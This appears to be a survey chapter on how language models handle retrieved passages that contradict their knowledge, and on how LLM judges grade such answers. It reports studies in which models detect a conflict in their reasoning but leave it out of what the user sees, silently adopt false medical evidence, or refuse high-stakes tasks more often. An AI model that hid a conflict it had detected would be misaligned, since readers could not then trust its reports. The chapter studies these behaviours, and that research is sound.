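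A test of missing or contradictory evidence needs normal passages as controls. A model that always replied "conflict" would score 100% on the inconsistent task, and one that always replied "unknown" would score 100% on the unanswerable task, but both would score close to zero on normal passages. The tester should also use the same instruction with every passage, so that its wording doesn't reveal which kind of passage follows.

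### Disclosure as a separate property

Disclosure means telling the reader that sources disagree. It is separate from the choice of answer, because a model can follow the passage or its own memory whether or not it mentions the conflict. It is also separate from detection, because a model may detect a conflict without mentioning it.

Sometimes the prompt prevents a model from reporting a conflict. *Language Bias under Conflicting Information in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) placed two contradictory facts in a text of about 1,000 words and asked about them. Almost every response gave only one answer, but the prompt had restricted responses to "only the full name". Without that restriction, models mentioned more of the conflicts but still failed to mention a large majority.

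*Silent Arbitration* (2026) found a similar gap with conflicting instructions instead of documents. Researchers gave models two incompatible personas (descriptions of how to behave). Models raised the conflict in 96% of responses when asked directly whether the personas were compatible, but half of their responses mentioned no tension when they were doing a task.

Ordinary support scores can't measure disclosure when passages contradict each other, because under the maximum rule each date passes if one leaflet supports it. Liu, Halfaker and colleagues (2026), in *ConflictScore*, instead check each claim against each document separately. For a claim $c$, let $D_c^+$ be the set of documents that support it and $D_c^-$ the set that contradict it. For a response with $n$ claims, their two scores are

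$$\text{CS-C} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{c}\mathbb{1}\big[D_c^+ \neq \emptyset \text{ and } D_c^- \neq \emptyset\big] \qquad \text{CS-R} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{c}\frac{|D_c^-|}{|D_c^+| + |D_c^-|}$$

The first is the share of claims that some documents support and others contradict. The second also reflects how many documents are on each side, and lower values are better for both.

Suppose the context contains the altered *Titanic* leaflet and a second leaflet that says only that the ship sank in 1912. Response A ("1915, after hitting an iceberg") makes one disputed claim and one undisputed claim, so its CS-C is 1/2. Its CS-R is 1/4, the average of 1/2 for the date and 0 for the iceberg. A response that said "One leaflet gives 1915 and the other gives 1912" would score 0 on both if the checker treated it as one claim, because a document counts as supporting a claim even if it supports only part of the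 claim.

Liu and colleagues tested three models on 100 contested questions, such as whether infinite scrolling is good web design. About half of the models' claims conflicted with some document (CS-C was 0.51 for GPT-5.4-Mini, 0.53 for GPT-5.4-Nano and 0.54 for Qwen3-32B). Prompts that encouraged balanced answers changed these scores by less than 0.02. A response can also lower its score by avoiding contested claims, so a low score doesn't mean that the reader learned about the disagreement.

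### Disclosure when a document contradicts the model

*Choosing a Side Is Not Enough* (Luo, Rath and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed study of disclosure so far. It tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Qwen3.6-27B and DeepSeek V4 Pro on documents that contradicted what the models knew about psychology, economics and health.

The researchers began with 150 questions from MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice test. A language model judged 142 of them suitable and picked the most convincing wrong answer to each. The researchers then kept the 86 questions that every tested model answered correctly at least 80% of the time without a document. For each question, a language model wrote one text supporting the wrong answer and one supporting the right answer. It wasn't told which was which, so the false texts probably didn't contain deliberate hints that they were false. A second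 step turned each text into a social media post, an encyclopedia-style article and a formal paper.

One question describes a man with a stab wound to the chest. The correct treatment is to drain fluid from around the heart, but the false documents recommend draining the space around the lungs. The user asks for help with either personal study notes (the low-stakes version) or an emergency department's treatment protocol (the high-stakes version), and the document is the same in both.

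The researchers first ran a simpler multiple-choice experiment using the encyclopedia-style articles and items from two existing tests, one of them *FaithEval*. The models read a false document, wrote a justification of two to four sentences and chose an answer. Claude Opus 4.8 judged whether each justification flagged the conflict. Every prompt contained a conflict, but only about a third of the justifications flagged it. GPT-5.4 flagged conflicts most often. The models were misled most by the psychology documents and also flagged those least.

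Gemini, Qwen and DeepSeek flagged conflicts substantially more often in their reasoning than in their justifications, so they left some conflicts they had detected out of the text meant for the user. Many chat products hide the reasoning by default, so a user might never see those warnings. Claude, by contrast, flagged many more conflicts in its justifications than in its reasoning. A reasoning trace is therefore an incomplete record of what a model has detected, and a tester who read only the traces would have underestimated how often Claude detected conflicts.

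Models that flagged a conflict were much more likely to keep their own answer. This doesn't show that flagging protects a model from false documents, because the model may mention the conflict as a result of rejecting the document. Models also sometimes mentioned a conflict and followed the document anyway, which Luo and colleagues call "flagged adoption". "Silent adoption", in which a model follows the document without mentioning a conflict, was more common. Flagged adoption was most visible in Gemini and Qwen.

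In the second experiment, which asked the models to carry out a user's request, GPT-5.4 usually did the task and had the highest rate of correcting the false claim. Claude Sonnet 5 refused high-stakes requests more often than the others, but when it did the task, it was less likely to flag the conflict. The label "refusal" is misleading for some of these responses. In a manual check of 74 refusals, only nine contained no output, and others offered an alternative or drafted a corrected version.

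Raising the stakes had little effect on how often models flagged a conflict, and the plausibility of the document mattered much more. The five models rated how plausible each encyclopedia-style document was. They flagged a conflict in nearly all responses to the least plausible documents, but in only about a quarter of responses to the most plausible. The top rating means that a document agrees with established knowledge, so the models failed to recognize these documents as false. They had chosen the right answer from a list beforehand, but spotting a false claim in a well-written article is probably harder.

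The documents that supported the right answers served as controls. Models flagged far fewer conflicts in them, but still flagged some. The study used no system prompt (standing instructions from a developer), so it doesn't show how much simply asking models to report conflicts would help.

### Response C and disclosure

Luo and colleagues' criteria separate the *Titanic* responses more usefully than an adherence score does. Suppose that the user provides only the altered leaflet. A judge would probably grade the first three responses like this:

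| Criterion | A: 1915, iceberg | B: 1912, iceberg | C: leaflet 1915, others 1912 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the task | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Flags the conflict | No | No | Yes |
| Says that the document's claim needs correcting | No | No | No |
| Separates the document's claims from the model's own | No | No | Yes |
| Helps the reader check the claim | No | No | Yes |

A sixth criterion, whether the model offers an alternative, applies only to refusals.

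A reader who noticed that response B's date differs from the leaflet's couldn't tell whether the model had corrected the leaflet or misread it. Response C makes the disagreement clear but not which date is right. Adding "1912 is correct" would probably satisfy the remaining criterion without hiding the leaflet's date.

If the retriever returns only the altered leaflet, C has an adherence score of 1/2. If it also returned a leaflet with the correct date, the context would support both halves of C, and the score would be 1. Adherence is therefore lower when an answer discloses a conflict between a passage and the model's memory than when it discloses one between two retrieved passages.

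## Evaluators that know the answer themselves

Suppose a model reads the altered leaflet, which dates the sinking of the *Titanic* to 1915, and faithfully answers "1915". A tester then asks an LLM judge whether the leaflet supports that answer. The judge probably learned in training that the ship sank in 1912, so it faces the same conflict as the model it is grading. It may fail the answer because 1915 is false, or pass another model's answer of "1912" because it is true.

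An evaluator that passed "1912" would be showing attestation bias, which McKenna and colleagues found in models performing NLI. Sun and colleagues saw GPT-4o make the opposite error. On 50 examples, its agreement with people had a kappa of 0.79, compared with 0.90 for people's agreement with each other, where 1 is perfect agreement.

Researchers still use language models to judge faithfulness. *Slow to See, Slow to Suppress* (September 2026) uses Llama 3 8B, a small model from 2024, to classify whether each response gives the remembered answer, the context's answer or neither. The same judge decides which questions the tested model can answer from memory, so its errors could affect both the choice of questions and the results.

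### Judges given a false reference answer

*Judging Against the Reference*, from January 2026, tests judges on a much simpler comparison. The judge sees a question, a short reference answer and a candidate answer of about a sentence, and decides whether the candidate is correct according to the reference. There is no passage to misread. The researchers replaced each reference with a false one and had GPT-4o write a candidate to match each version, which gives four pairings:

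| Reference | Candidate's answer to "Who is Mowgli's main enemy?" | Right verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Shere Khan (original) | Shere Khan | Correct |
| Shere Khan (original) | Bing Russell | Incorrect |
| Bing Russell (swapped) | Shere Khan | Incorrect |
| Bing Russell (swapped) | Bing Russell | Correct |

For references of version $r$, either original ($o$) or swapped ($s$), let $P_r$ be the share of matching candidates that the judge passes and $F_r$ the share of non-matching candidates that it fails. Each question has one candidate of each kind, so the judge's accuracy is the average of the two shares:

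$$A_r = \frac{P_r + F_r}{2}$$

The accuracy gap is the loss that comes from swapping the references:

$$\text{gap} = A_o - A_s$$

A judge that ignored the reference and graded from accurate memory would score 100% with the original references and 0% with the swapped ones. A judge that marked every candidate answer wrong would score 50% with either set.

The study tested thirteen judges on four question sets. The results below are for SciQ, a set of science questions, with substitutes drawn at random from answers of the same type. All figures are percentages, and the last two columns show the judges' errors with swapped references.

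| Judge | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, swapped | Matching answers failed | Original answers passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98.5 | 49.8 | 86.0 | 14.5 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 96.0 | 36.2 | 69.7 | 57.9 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 92.7 | 35.1 | 52.9 | 76.9 |
| Qwen-3-30B | 98.6 | 49.3 | 85.3 | 16.1 |
| Qwen-3-4B, thinking | 98.3 | 58.3 | 7.3 | 76.0 |
| Qwen-3-30B, thinking | 99.0 | 85.2 | 5.6 | 25.4 |
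| GPT-5 | 97.6 | 95.3 | 1.2 | 8.2 |

GPT-4o rejected 86% of the candidate answers that matched the swapped reference, although most of them restated it. The thinking versions of Qwen-3, which reason before giving a verdict, rarely made that error. Their main error was accepting the original answer when it differed from the reference.

The two errors bias a faithfulness score in opposite directions. Suppose a model gives the swapped answer to 80 of 100 such questions and the original answer to the other 20, so its true faithfulness is 80%. With the error rates in the table, GPT-4o would measure 14%, the thinking version of Qwen-3-4B would measure 89%, and GPT-5 would measure 81%.

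These are close to the worst results in the study. When GPT-5 proposed plausible false answers to replace the random substitutes, GPT-4o's accuracy on SciQ fell only from 99.1% to 77.1%, and Llama-3.3-70B's from 92.0% to 78.8%. Random substitutes can be absurd. One swapped reference gives the University of California 126 campuses instead of 10, which a judge might reasonably take for a data error.

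The grading prompt also affects the size of the gap. Explicitly telling GPT-4o to rely only on the reference reduced its gap on SciQ with random swaps from 48.7 points to 34.1, so unclear instructions explain some of the gap but not most of it. With a grading prompt from earlier research, the gap grew to 74.3 points.

### Whether memory causes the errors

Two patterns in *Judging Against the Reference* suggest that the judges' own knowledge causes the gap. The gap was larger when the false reference named a famous person, such as Dwayne Johnson as the star of *The Elephant Man*, than when it named an obscure one. It was also larger for facts that never change than for fast-changing ones, which a model is less likely to know firmly.

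In a further test, the researchers took questions on which a judge's closed-book answer differed from the original reference, and made the judge's answer the new reference. On NQ-Open, a version of Natural Questions without passages, the gap almost disappeared, so the change of reference alone doesn't explain the judges' failures.

This is weaker evidence about memory than the paper suggests. On these questions, the original reference is the one that contradicts the judge. If conflict alone caused the errors, judges should have done worse with the original references than with the swapped ones, but the gap was zero. Perhaps judges hold only weak beliefs on questions they get wrong, and accept another answer when they see it. Some of the pairs are also close in meaning, such as "separationism" and "secularism".

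### Larger judges and reasoning judges

*Judging Against the Reference* concludes that greater capacity doesn't solve the problem. This holds for model size among judges that don't reason before judging. On NQ-Open with random swaps, Qwen-2.5-32B lost 30.4 points, more than the 23.7 that Qwen-2.5-7B lost.

The claim conflicts with the paper's own results if it is about capability in general. GPT-5 lost at most 2.8 points in any of the eight combinations of question set and type of swap. On SciQ with random swaps, the thinking version of Qwen-3-30B lost 13.8 points, compared with 49.3 for the ordinary version. The 4-billion-parameter thinking version lost 40.0 points, so size also helped the thinking versions. GPT-5 dates from August 2025, so this test may now be easy for leading models.

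Writing out reasoning isn't enough to produce the improvement. When the researchers told GPT-4o to reason before its verdict, its gap on SciQ grew from 48.7 to 66.2 points with random swaps but shrank from 22.0 to 17.8 with plausible ones. On the Mowgli question, GPT-4o wrote that the reference was incorrect and that the right answer was Shere Khan, then marked the candidate that matched the reference as wrong. Training a model to reason seems to help more than asking for reasoning in the prompt, but the ordinary and thinking versions of Qwen-3 may also differ in other ways.

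### One set of outputs, two judges

A judge that fails when checking against a short reference answer may do better with a retrieved passage. Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input*, studied judges checking text against a longer source. They gave nine open models, with 1.7 billion to 122 billion parameters, sets of one to nine facts about Czech and Slovak topics. Each model had to express all the facts in a set in one or two sentences, in English, Czech, Slovak or Upper Sorbian, a language with about 25,000 speakers.

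The facts came in three versions. Factual sets were true, counterfactual sets replaced real names and dates with random others of the same type, and fictional sets used invented names. In one counterfactual set, the Battle of White Mountain took place in 2013. Llama 4 Scout wrote 1620, the real date, despite an instruction to preserve every value.

LLM judges scored each output for faithfulness from 1 to 5. Kimi K3, the main judge, scored outputs from counterfactual sets 0.049 points lower on average than outputs from the matching factual sets. When DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview scored the same outputs, the gap was 0.177 points, more than three times as large.

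The judges also disagreed about the kinds of errors. For the two largest models, DeepSeek flagged invented information in 3.2% of outputs from sets the models had classified as factual and 10.7% of outputs from sets they had classified as counterfactual. Kimi's figures were 0.6% and 0.7%. A researcher using only DeepSeek could have concluded that conflict more than triples the rate of invention.

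Kochelka and colleagues also scored 648 outputs themselves, which shows how each judge's errors varied with the condition:

| | Factual | Fictional | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi's mean score, matched outputs | 4.49 | 4.46 | 4.44 |
| Kimi's score minus the human score, labelled sample | +0.35 | +0.25 | +0.16 |

Kimi scored outputs too high in every condition, and factual outputs by the most. The difference between +0.35 and +0.16 is 0.19 points, about four times the 0.049 penalty that Kimi measured. The labelled sample deliberately includes many low-scoring outputs, so this difference may not hold for all the outputs. If it did, the judge's bias would account for the entire penalty, and the models would have been slightly more faithful to counterfactual facts than to true ones. The bias is large enough that the measured penalty is weak evidence about the models' faithfulness.

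The small penalty isn't good evidence that conflict is harmless, either. Even the best of the nine models identified the type of input correctly only 54% of the time, compared with about 33% for guessing. Many of the false facts probably didn't contradict anything the models knew.

It is also unclear whether memory causes Kimi's bias. When the researchers asked Kimi to classify the sentences, it labelled 44% of the factual ones counterfactual. It scored the sentences it considered counterfactual higher than people did, not lower. Random swaps also produce strange sentences that may be harder to grade, such as one in which a national park is named after a railway station building.

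Instructions did not remove the judges' bias. The grading prompt already included instructions to treat every supplied fact as true and never to penalize implausibility. Adding a line that identified the input as factual, fictional or counterfactual raised DeepSeek's scores by 0.148 points, mostly on counterfactual outputs, but lowered its agreement with people (weighted kappa fell from 0.592 to 0.499). For Kimi, the extra line made no more difference than rerunning the same prompt.

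### How a judge can create or hide a drop

A simple calculation shows how a judge whose errors depend on the condition can produce a false finding. Suppose that a model is equally faithful to true and false passages, but the judge often fails faithful answers when the passage is false:

| | True passages | False passages |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that are faithful | 90% | 90% |
| Faithful answers that the judge passes | 98% | 70% |
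| Unfaithful answers that the judge passes | 2% | 5% |
| Measured faithfulness | 88.4% | 63.5% |

The measured rates combine the answers that the judge passes correctly with those it passes by mistake:

$$0.9 \times 0.98 + 0.1 \times 0.02 = 0.884 \qquad 0.9 \times 0.70 + 0.1 \times 0.05 = 0.635$$

The tester would report that false passages reduce faithfulness by about 25 points, although the model behaved the same way in both conditions. An ordinary check of the judge could easily miss the problem. If 95% of the answers in the check came from true passages, the judge would agree with people on 96.7% of answers overall but on only 72.5% of answers from false passages.

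A judge can also hide a drop in faithfulness. Suppose that false passages reduce actual faithfulness to 60%, and that the judge passes 98% of the faithful answers but also 75% of the unfaithful ones, because it recognizes them as true. It would measure 88.8% faithfulness, almost the same as for true passages. The 75% figure is realistic for some judges, since the thinking version of Qwen-3-4B passed 76% of the original answers in the SciQ test.

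### Human labels in every condition

If people label some of the answers, a tester can estimate the judge's error rates and correct for them. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a formula from 1978 that statisticians developed for imperfect diagnostic tests. Let $\hat{p}$ be the share of answers that the judge passes, $q_1$ the share of good answers that it passes, and $q_0$ the share of bad answers that it fails. The corrected rate is

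$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{\hat{p} + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}$$

In the first example above, this recovers the true rate in both conditions:

$$\frac{0.884 + 0.98 - 1}{0.98 + 0.98 - 1} = 0.90 \qquad \frac{0.635 + 0.95 - 1}{0.95 + 0.70 - 1} = 0.90$$

The correction works only if the tester measures error rates separately for each condition. Using the error rates from true passages for both conditions would give corrected figures of 90% and 64%, so the false finding would remain. Averaging the error rates across the two conditions would give 105%, which is impossible, and 75%.

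*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) describes the same danger when comparing models. Using one set of judge error rates for all models can bias the comparison if the judge errs more on one model's answers than on another's. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds the judge's error rates into the estimate and has a version for judges whose performance varies across the data.

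Human labels are expensive, and using them to correct a poor judge can give a less precise estimate than using them alone. Suppose that people label 100 randomly chosen answers in each condition and find 90 faithful, and that the judge grades an unlimited number of others. By Lee and colleagues' variance formula, the corrected rate would have a 95% margin of error of about 3 percentage points for true passages and 13 for false ones. The human labels alone would give a margin of about 6 points in either condition. The judge is therefore worth using on the true passages, but on the false ones the tester would do better to report only the human labels.

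Human annotators also have prior knowledge, so they too may hesitate to accept "1915". The annotators in Kochelka and colleagues' study agreed on written guidelines and discussed unclear cases, but each output received only one final label.

A human check can also show that a judge's errors are too rare to explain a result. People checked 100 of the summaries in the study by Zahraei and colleagues, and the judge agreed with them on all 100. If half of those summaries were of documents that opposed models' beliefs, the judge's error rate on such documents is probably below 6%, which is far too low to produce Claude Sonnet 4.6's overall gap of 32 points.

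### Reasoning judges at strict thresholds

GPT-5's results make a reasoning judge look like the natural remedy, but reasoning has a cost that average accuracy doesn't show. Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning's Razor*, ran judges with and without reasoning on HaluBench, a collection of RAG answers from six datasets. The judge flags answers that the context doesn't support. A false alarm is a flag on a faithful answer, and a tester can limit false alarms by raising the probability that the judge must reach before flagging anything. The table gives results for QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, in percent:

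| | With reasoning | Without reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 85.8 | 81.4 |
| Unfaithful answers caught, with 1% false alarms | 39.2 | 51.8 |
| Unfaithful answers caught, with 3% false alarms | 62.0 | 61.6 |
| Unfaithful answers caught, with 5% false alarms | 69.1 | 65.6 |

Reasoning improved the judge's accuracy, but the judge caught fewer unfaithful answers under the strictest limit on false alarms. This happened because reasoning pushed the judge's probabilities towards 0 or 1, even when the verdict was wrong. If some faithful answers get a probability near 1 of being unfaithful, the threshold has to be extremely high to exclude them, and many unfaithful answers then fall below it.

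The effect varies between datasets. On CovidQA, where the reasoning judge already made few false alarms, it caught 70.6% of unfaithful answers at the 1% limit, compared with 26.6% without reasoning. Averaging the probabilities from the two modes raised the share caught to 79.2%. On other datasets, Chegini and colleagues found that the average generally performed about as well as the better mode.

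False alarms matter most to a company that blocks or rewrites every flagged answer. A researcher who compares true and false passages can tolerate more of them if the rate is similar in both conditions. Chegini and colleagues don't report a condition with false passages, so their study doesn't show whether reasoning brings the two rates closer together. A threshold set on true passages may also fail on false ones. In the worked example, the judge flags 2% of faithful answers when the passages are true and 30% when they are false.

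### Matching and multiple choice

A program can grade a counterfactual test by searching each response for "1915" and "1912", so prior knowledge about the *Titanic* can't affect the grade. It would have accepted the Bing Russell answer that GPT-4o rejected.

Matching is reliable only when answers are short and predictable. In *Judging Against the Reference*, one candidate meant to express "separationism" reads "The term refers to separation of church and state", which doesn't contain the word. Responses that give both dates, like response C, are also easy to misclassify. A sensible compromise is to let the program grade short responses that contain only one of the two answers and have people read the rest.

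Multiple choice doesn't need a judge, and Sun and colleagues adopted it after seeing how conflict affected their judge. But the format gives the model the remembered answer as an option, and it can't measure how much of a long answer the passage supports or whether the model would have mentioned the conflict unprompted.

### Several judges

Adding judges helps if they make different mistakes. Kohli (2026) tested this in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* using NLI, a task close to checking support. Nine models from seven families labelled 1,000 sentence pairs from each of two datasets, and a third dataset tested a related kind of inference. Each item had labels from 100 people, and the majority label counted as correct.

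If $k$ judges have an average correlation $\bar{\phi}$ between their errors, they are worth roughly this many independent judges:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\bar{\phi}}$$

On the main dataset, the average correlation between judges was 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2, independent judges. Their majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single judge was right 71.8% of the time. On the other two datasets, the best judge was more accurate than the majority vote by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items in the main dataset, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. Accuracy was low partly because a third of the items were among those that people disagreed about most.

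Kohli didn't test false premises, but voting is unlikely to work better on them. Nine models trained on much the same text will all have learned that the *Titanic* sank in 1912, and a majority vote won't correct a mistake that comes from this shared knowledge.

A second judge is more useful as a check on the first. Kochelka and colleagues used one and found that the size of the counterfactual penalty depended heavily on the judge. If the two judges, Kimi and DeepSeek, had agreed, the penalty could still have come from a bias they shared, which only the human labels could have revealed.

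## Whether an answer should follow a false passage

Benchmarks differ on what a model should do with a false passage. FaithEval's counterfactual task gives credit for repeating the passage's false answer, while RGB, by Chen and colleagues, gives credit for reporting and correcting the error. A model could do well on both by following their different prompts, but a score alone doesn't show which prompt produced it. *aiXamine* (2025), a collection of safety and security tests, includes FaithEval, so a model that repeats false science from a passage scores higher on part of a safety evaluation.

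### Reasons to follow the passage, and objections

The most common argument for following retrieved text is that it contains information the model lacks. *SPARK* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) points to up-to-date and specialized information not in the training data. If a company changed its refund policy last month, a model that contradicts the new policy document is almost certainly wrong.

This is a good reason to trust documents when the model can't answer from memory, but a weaker one when it can. Pham Van and Tran cite a finding that 57% of web queries retrieve paragraphs that contradict each other, so many retrieved paragraphs must be false or out of date. Memory isn't reliably better. Without any documents, the larger of their two models, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, answered 43.4% of their test questions correctly and 44.6% wrongly. Li and colleagues' method aims to make models more faithful,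 but even it can strengthen the influence of memory as well as weaken it, because the retrieved evidence may be unreliable.

Another argument for following the document is that people can trace the answer. Readers can check the source sentence, and whoever maintains the documents can correct it, which fixes later answers. An answer from memory has no such source. But tracing only helps if someone does it. In May 2024, Google's search engine gave answers telling people to put glue in their pizza sauce and to eat a rock every day. Pham Van and Tran report that both answers were faithful to retrieved pages, one a joke in a forum thread and the other a satirical article. Both answers would have received full marks for adherence. Pham Van and Tran add that the language model had learned correct information that contradicted the pages, and that nothing in the answers showed this. They don't report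 testing what the model had learned, but it is hard to believe that it had not learned that glue isn't food.

Traceability also doesn't require a model to repeat the claim as fact, only to cite the source. The answer "A forum post suggests adding glue, but glue is not safe to eat" is just as easy to trace.

The remaining argument is that the user may have asked for the document's answer. Jin, Yang and Chen (2026), in *When Context Misleads*, make this the deciding factor. They give a model the same question and context under two instructions. In strict mode, it must answer according to the context. In truth mode, it must treat the context as possibly misleading and give the factually correct answer. For the *Titanic* leaflet, the right answers would be:

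| Instruction | True leaflet | False leaflet |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | 1912 | 1915 |
| Truth | 1912 | 1912 |

A model that always follows the leaflet and a model that always answers from memory each get three of the four cells right. Only a model that responds to the instruction gets all four.

Their method adjusts the model's predictions as it writes. It compares the probability of each possible next token $v$ under the user's own prompt with its probability under a prompt to follow the context and under prompts to answer from memory:

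$$p_{\text{final}}(v) \propto p_{\text{user}}(v)\left(\frac{p_{\text{context}}(v)}{p_{\text{memory}}(v)}\right)^{\lambda}$$

A positive $\lambda$ favours the context and a negative one favours memory. Suppose the user's prompt gives "1915" a probability of 0.6 and "1912" a probability of 0.4, the context prompt gives 0.9 and 0.1, and the memory prompts give 0.1 and 0.9. With $\lambda = -0.5$, the probability of "1912" rises from 0.4 to 0.86. The method sets $\lambda$ partly from the instruction and partly from how confident each set of predictions is. The starting level of trust in the context is 90% in strict mode and 30% in truth mode.

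On questions with false contexts, Jin and colleagues report gains of up to 65.4 percentage points over ordinary RAG with the same prompts, across five models and three sets of 500 questions. The largest gain is not typical, but it shows that with ordinary RAG at least one model often followed a false context even after the prompt told it to be sceptical.

Many people ask a question without giving any instruction about how to use the retrieved text. Even when there is an instruction, it settles whether the answer should follow a false passage only if it reflects what the reader wants. For example, the developer of a hospital's chatbot may have written "answer only from the documents", while the nurse who reads the answer wants to know what is safe. Most people would also want some limit on what a model will repeat without comment, whatever the instruction.

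### False evidence about medical treatments

Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithfulness vs. Safety*, looked for such a limit. They began with 203 questions from reviews by Cochrane, an organization that summarizes medical evidence. Each question asks whether an outcome is higher, lower or the same with one treatment than with another, and comes with the abstracts or full texts of the relevant clinical trials. GPT-5-mini then replaced the treatment, in both the question and the trials, with something else:

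| Replacement | Example | What the model must overlook to accept the trials |
|---|---|---|
| A made-up word | blirbex | Nothing, since it has no knowledge of the word |
| Another medical treatment | penicillin | That the treatment is for a different condition |
| An everyday object | bowling ball | Common sense |
| A toxic or illicit substance | mustard gas | Basic medical knowledge |

In the MedCounterFact dataset, the names of substances such as cocaine are followed by "(toxic dose)". The dataset has 809 items, with 200 involving toxic substances and 203 of each of the other three kinds. The toxic group is smaller because GPT-5-mini refused to write three of its items.

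They tested nine models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5-mini and Llama 3.1 405B. They measured how often a model answered "uncertain" and its evidence adherence rate, which is how often its answer matched the experts' original conclusion. A model could reach that conclusion only by treating the bowling ball or mustard gas as a real treatment.

Models were more often uncertain about the replacements when they were not given the trials. When they were, they answered much as they had for the real treatments, and no model refused. Results for toxic substances were similar to those for made-up words. Telling the model that it was an experienced clinician made no difference. An instruction to be sceptical of implausible evidence helped somewhat, but replacing the real treatment still raised each model's average rate of "uncertain" answers by less than 13 percentage points.

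The models' written reasoning rarely contained an objection. One response stated that cocaine would not be part of an HIV treatment and questioned the article. Another guessed that "SIM card" might mean a flat, absorbable material. A third calculated the difference between the "ladder" group and the standard group without comment. When the prompt included trials of toxic substances, up to 80% of responses showed no sign that anything was wrong. Claude Sonnet 4.5 classified the responses, and the true figure may be a little lower because, in a human check of 70, it recognized only 14 of the 19 that hinted at a problem without stating it.

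A case study of the word "toaster" suggests how this happens. The researchers trained a simple classifier on Qwen2.5-7B's internal activations to tell treatments from everyday objects. At the first mention in the altered trials, the activations for "toaster" resembled those for an object. After about six mentions, the classifier consistently labelled it a treatment. Inserting "toaster" into random sentences from other trials did not have this effect. The model may have been treating the word as a name for whatever the trial was testing, as a person might if a new drug were named "Toaster".

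Mo and colleagues also tried two remedies on two small models. In one, Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged implausible or dangerous evidence beforehand. The other showed the model its own closed-book answer beside the trials. Both remedies made the models slightly more uncertain, but the models still tended to accept the evidence.

The researchers don't say how models should respond to every false context. A high evidence adherence rate is not in itself a failure, because the questions follow the template "Given these studies", which asks what the trials found. The multiple-choice prompt also defines "uncertain" in terms of imprecise or missing evidence, which doesn't describe a clear trial result about mustard gas. The missing warnings are harder to defend, because the prompt asked for a written rationale in which any model could have objected. A response that reported the trials and added that mustard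 gas is a poison would have been both faithful and safe.

These results may not hold for the strongest current models, which are much newer. Luo and colleagues' 2026 study, which included Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4, found that models flagged a conflict in nearly all responses to the least plausible documents. But the documents in that study argued openly for a false claim, while MedCounterFact's are ordinary trial reports with one term replaced.

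### Trusting a passage as a decision

If the user wants the true answer, the choice between a passage and memory is a decision under uncertainty. Pham Van and Tran analyse it this way. A correct answer scores +1, a wrong one scores −1 and an abstention scores 0. If an answer has probability $q$ of being true, the expected score for giving it is

$$q - (1 - q) = 2q - 1$$

This is positive only when $q$ is above 1/2, so the best policy is to give the most probable answer if its probability exceeds 1/2 and to abstain otherwise. A system that gives 1912 a 55% chance and 1915 a 40% chance should answer 1912. If the chances are 45% and 40%, it should abstain, although 1912 is still the better guess.

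The probabilities depend partly on how often retrieved contexts are right in the place where the system is used. Call this share $\pi$. It may be close to 1 for a hospital's own guidelines and much lower for internet forums. A fixed rule, in their sense, is any method that ignores $\pi$. Its average score is a mixture of its scores on right and wrong contexts:

$$S(\pi) = \pi\, S_{\text{right}} + (1 - \pi)\, S_{\text{wrong}}$$

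On a graph, this is a straight line. In their experiments with Qwen, methods that follow the context scored 64 to 72 on right contexts and −57 to −74 on wrong ones, where 100 means that every answer is correct and −100 that every answer is wrong. Take a rule that scores 68 and −65. It breaks even when

$$68\pi - 65(1 - \pi) = 0, \qquad \pi = \frac{65}{133} \approx 0.49$$

If fewer than about 49% of contexts are right, a system that refused every question would score higher. The table compares the two policies:

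| Share of right contexts | Follow the context | Always abstain | Better of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −51.7 | 0 | 0 |
| 25% | −31.8 | 0 | 0 |
| 50% | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 |
| 75% | 34.8 | 0 | 34.8 |
| 90% | 54.7 | 0 | 54.7 |

The last column is flat up to 49% and then rises. Every other rule adds a straight line, and someone who knows $\pi$ can always pick the highest line at that point. The resulting curve can only bend upwards, so it is convex, and no fixed rule can rise above it. If one company's contexts are right 25% of the time and another's 75%, following the context at both would average 1.5 and abstaining at both would average 0, but choosing the better policy for each would average 17.4.

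The theorem shows only that knowing $\pi$ can't reduce the best attainable score, not how large the benefit is. If a fixed rule did well on both right and wrong contexts, its score plotted against $\pi$ would also be a straight line, and that line might lie very close to the curve.

### Results on GRACE

Pham Van and Tran built GRACE from Wikidata to measure the gap. Each question appears with four versions of the same facts: the original, one missing a fact needed for the answer, one with a wrong answer in place of the right one, and one with both answers. Because the question and the model's knowledge stay the same, only the change in context can cause a systematic difference in score.

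They ran thirteen methods on 675 questions. The table shows scores for five of them and for their own system, all using Qwen:

| Method | Right | Fact missing | Wrong | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One prompt that permits both sources | 70.5 | 37.3 | −63.9 | 46.5 |
| FaithfulRAG, which follows the context | 71.4 | 37.9 | −74.1 | 49.6 |
| USC, which compares several sampled answers | 71.6 | 45.9 | −56.9 | 57.2 |
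| Astute RAG, which starts from memory | 40.1 | 24.6 | −8.4 | 30.4 |
| GenRead, which ignores the context | 1.2 | 1.0 | −1.5 | −1.5 |
| Their system | 64.3 | 44.1 | 17.9 | 55.0 |

None of the existing methods did well on both right and wrong contexts. The single prompt is better than Astute RAG when more than about 65% of contexts are right, and worse below that.

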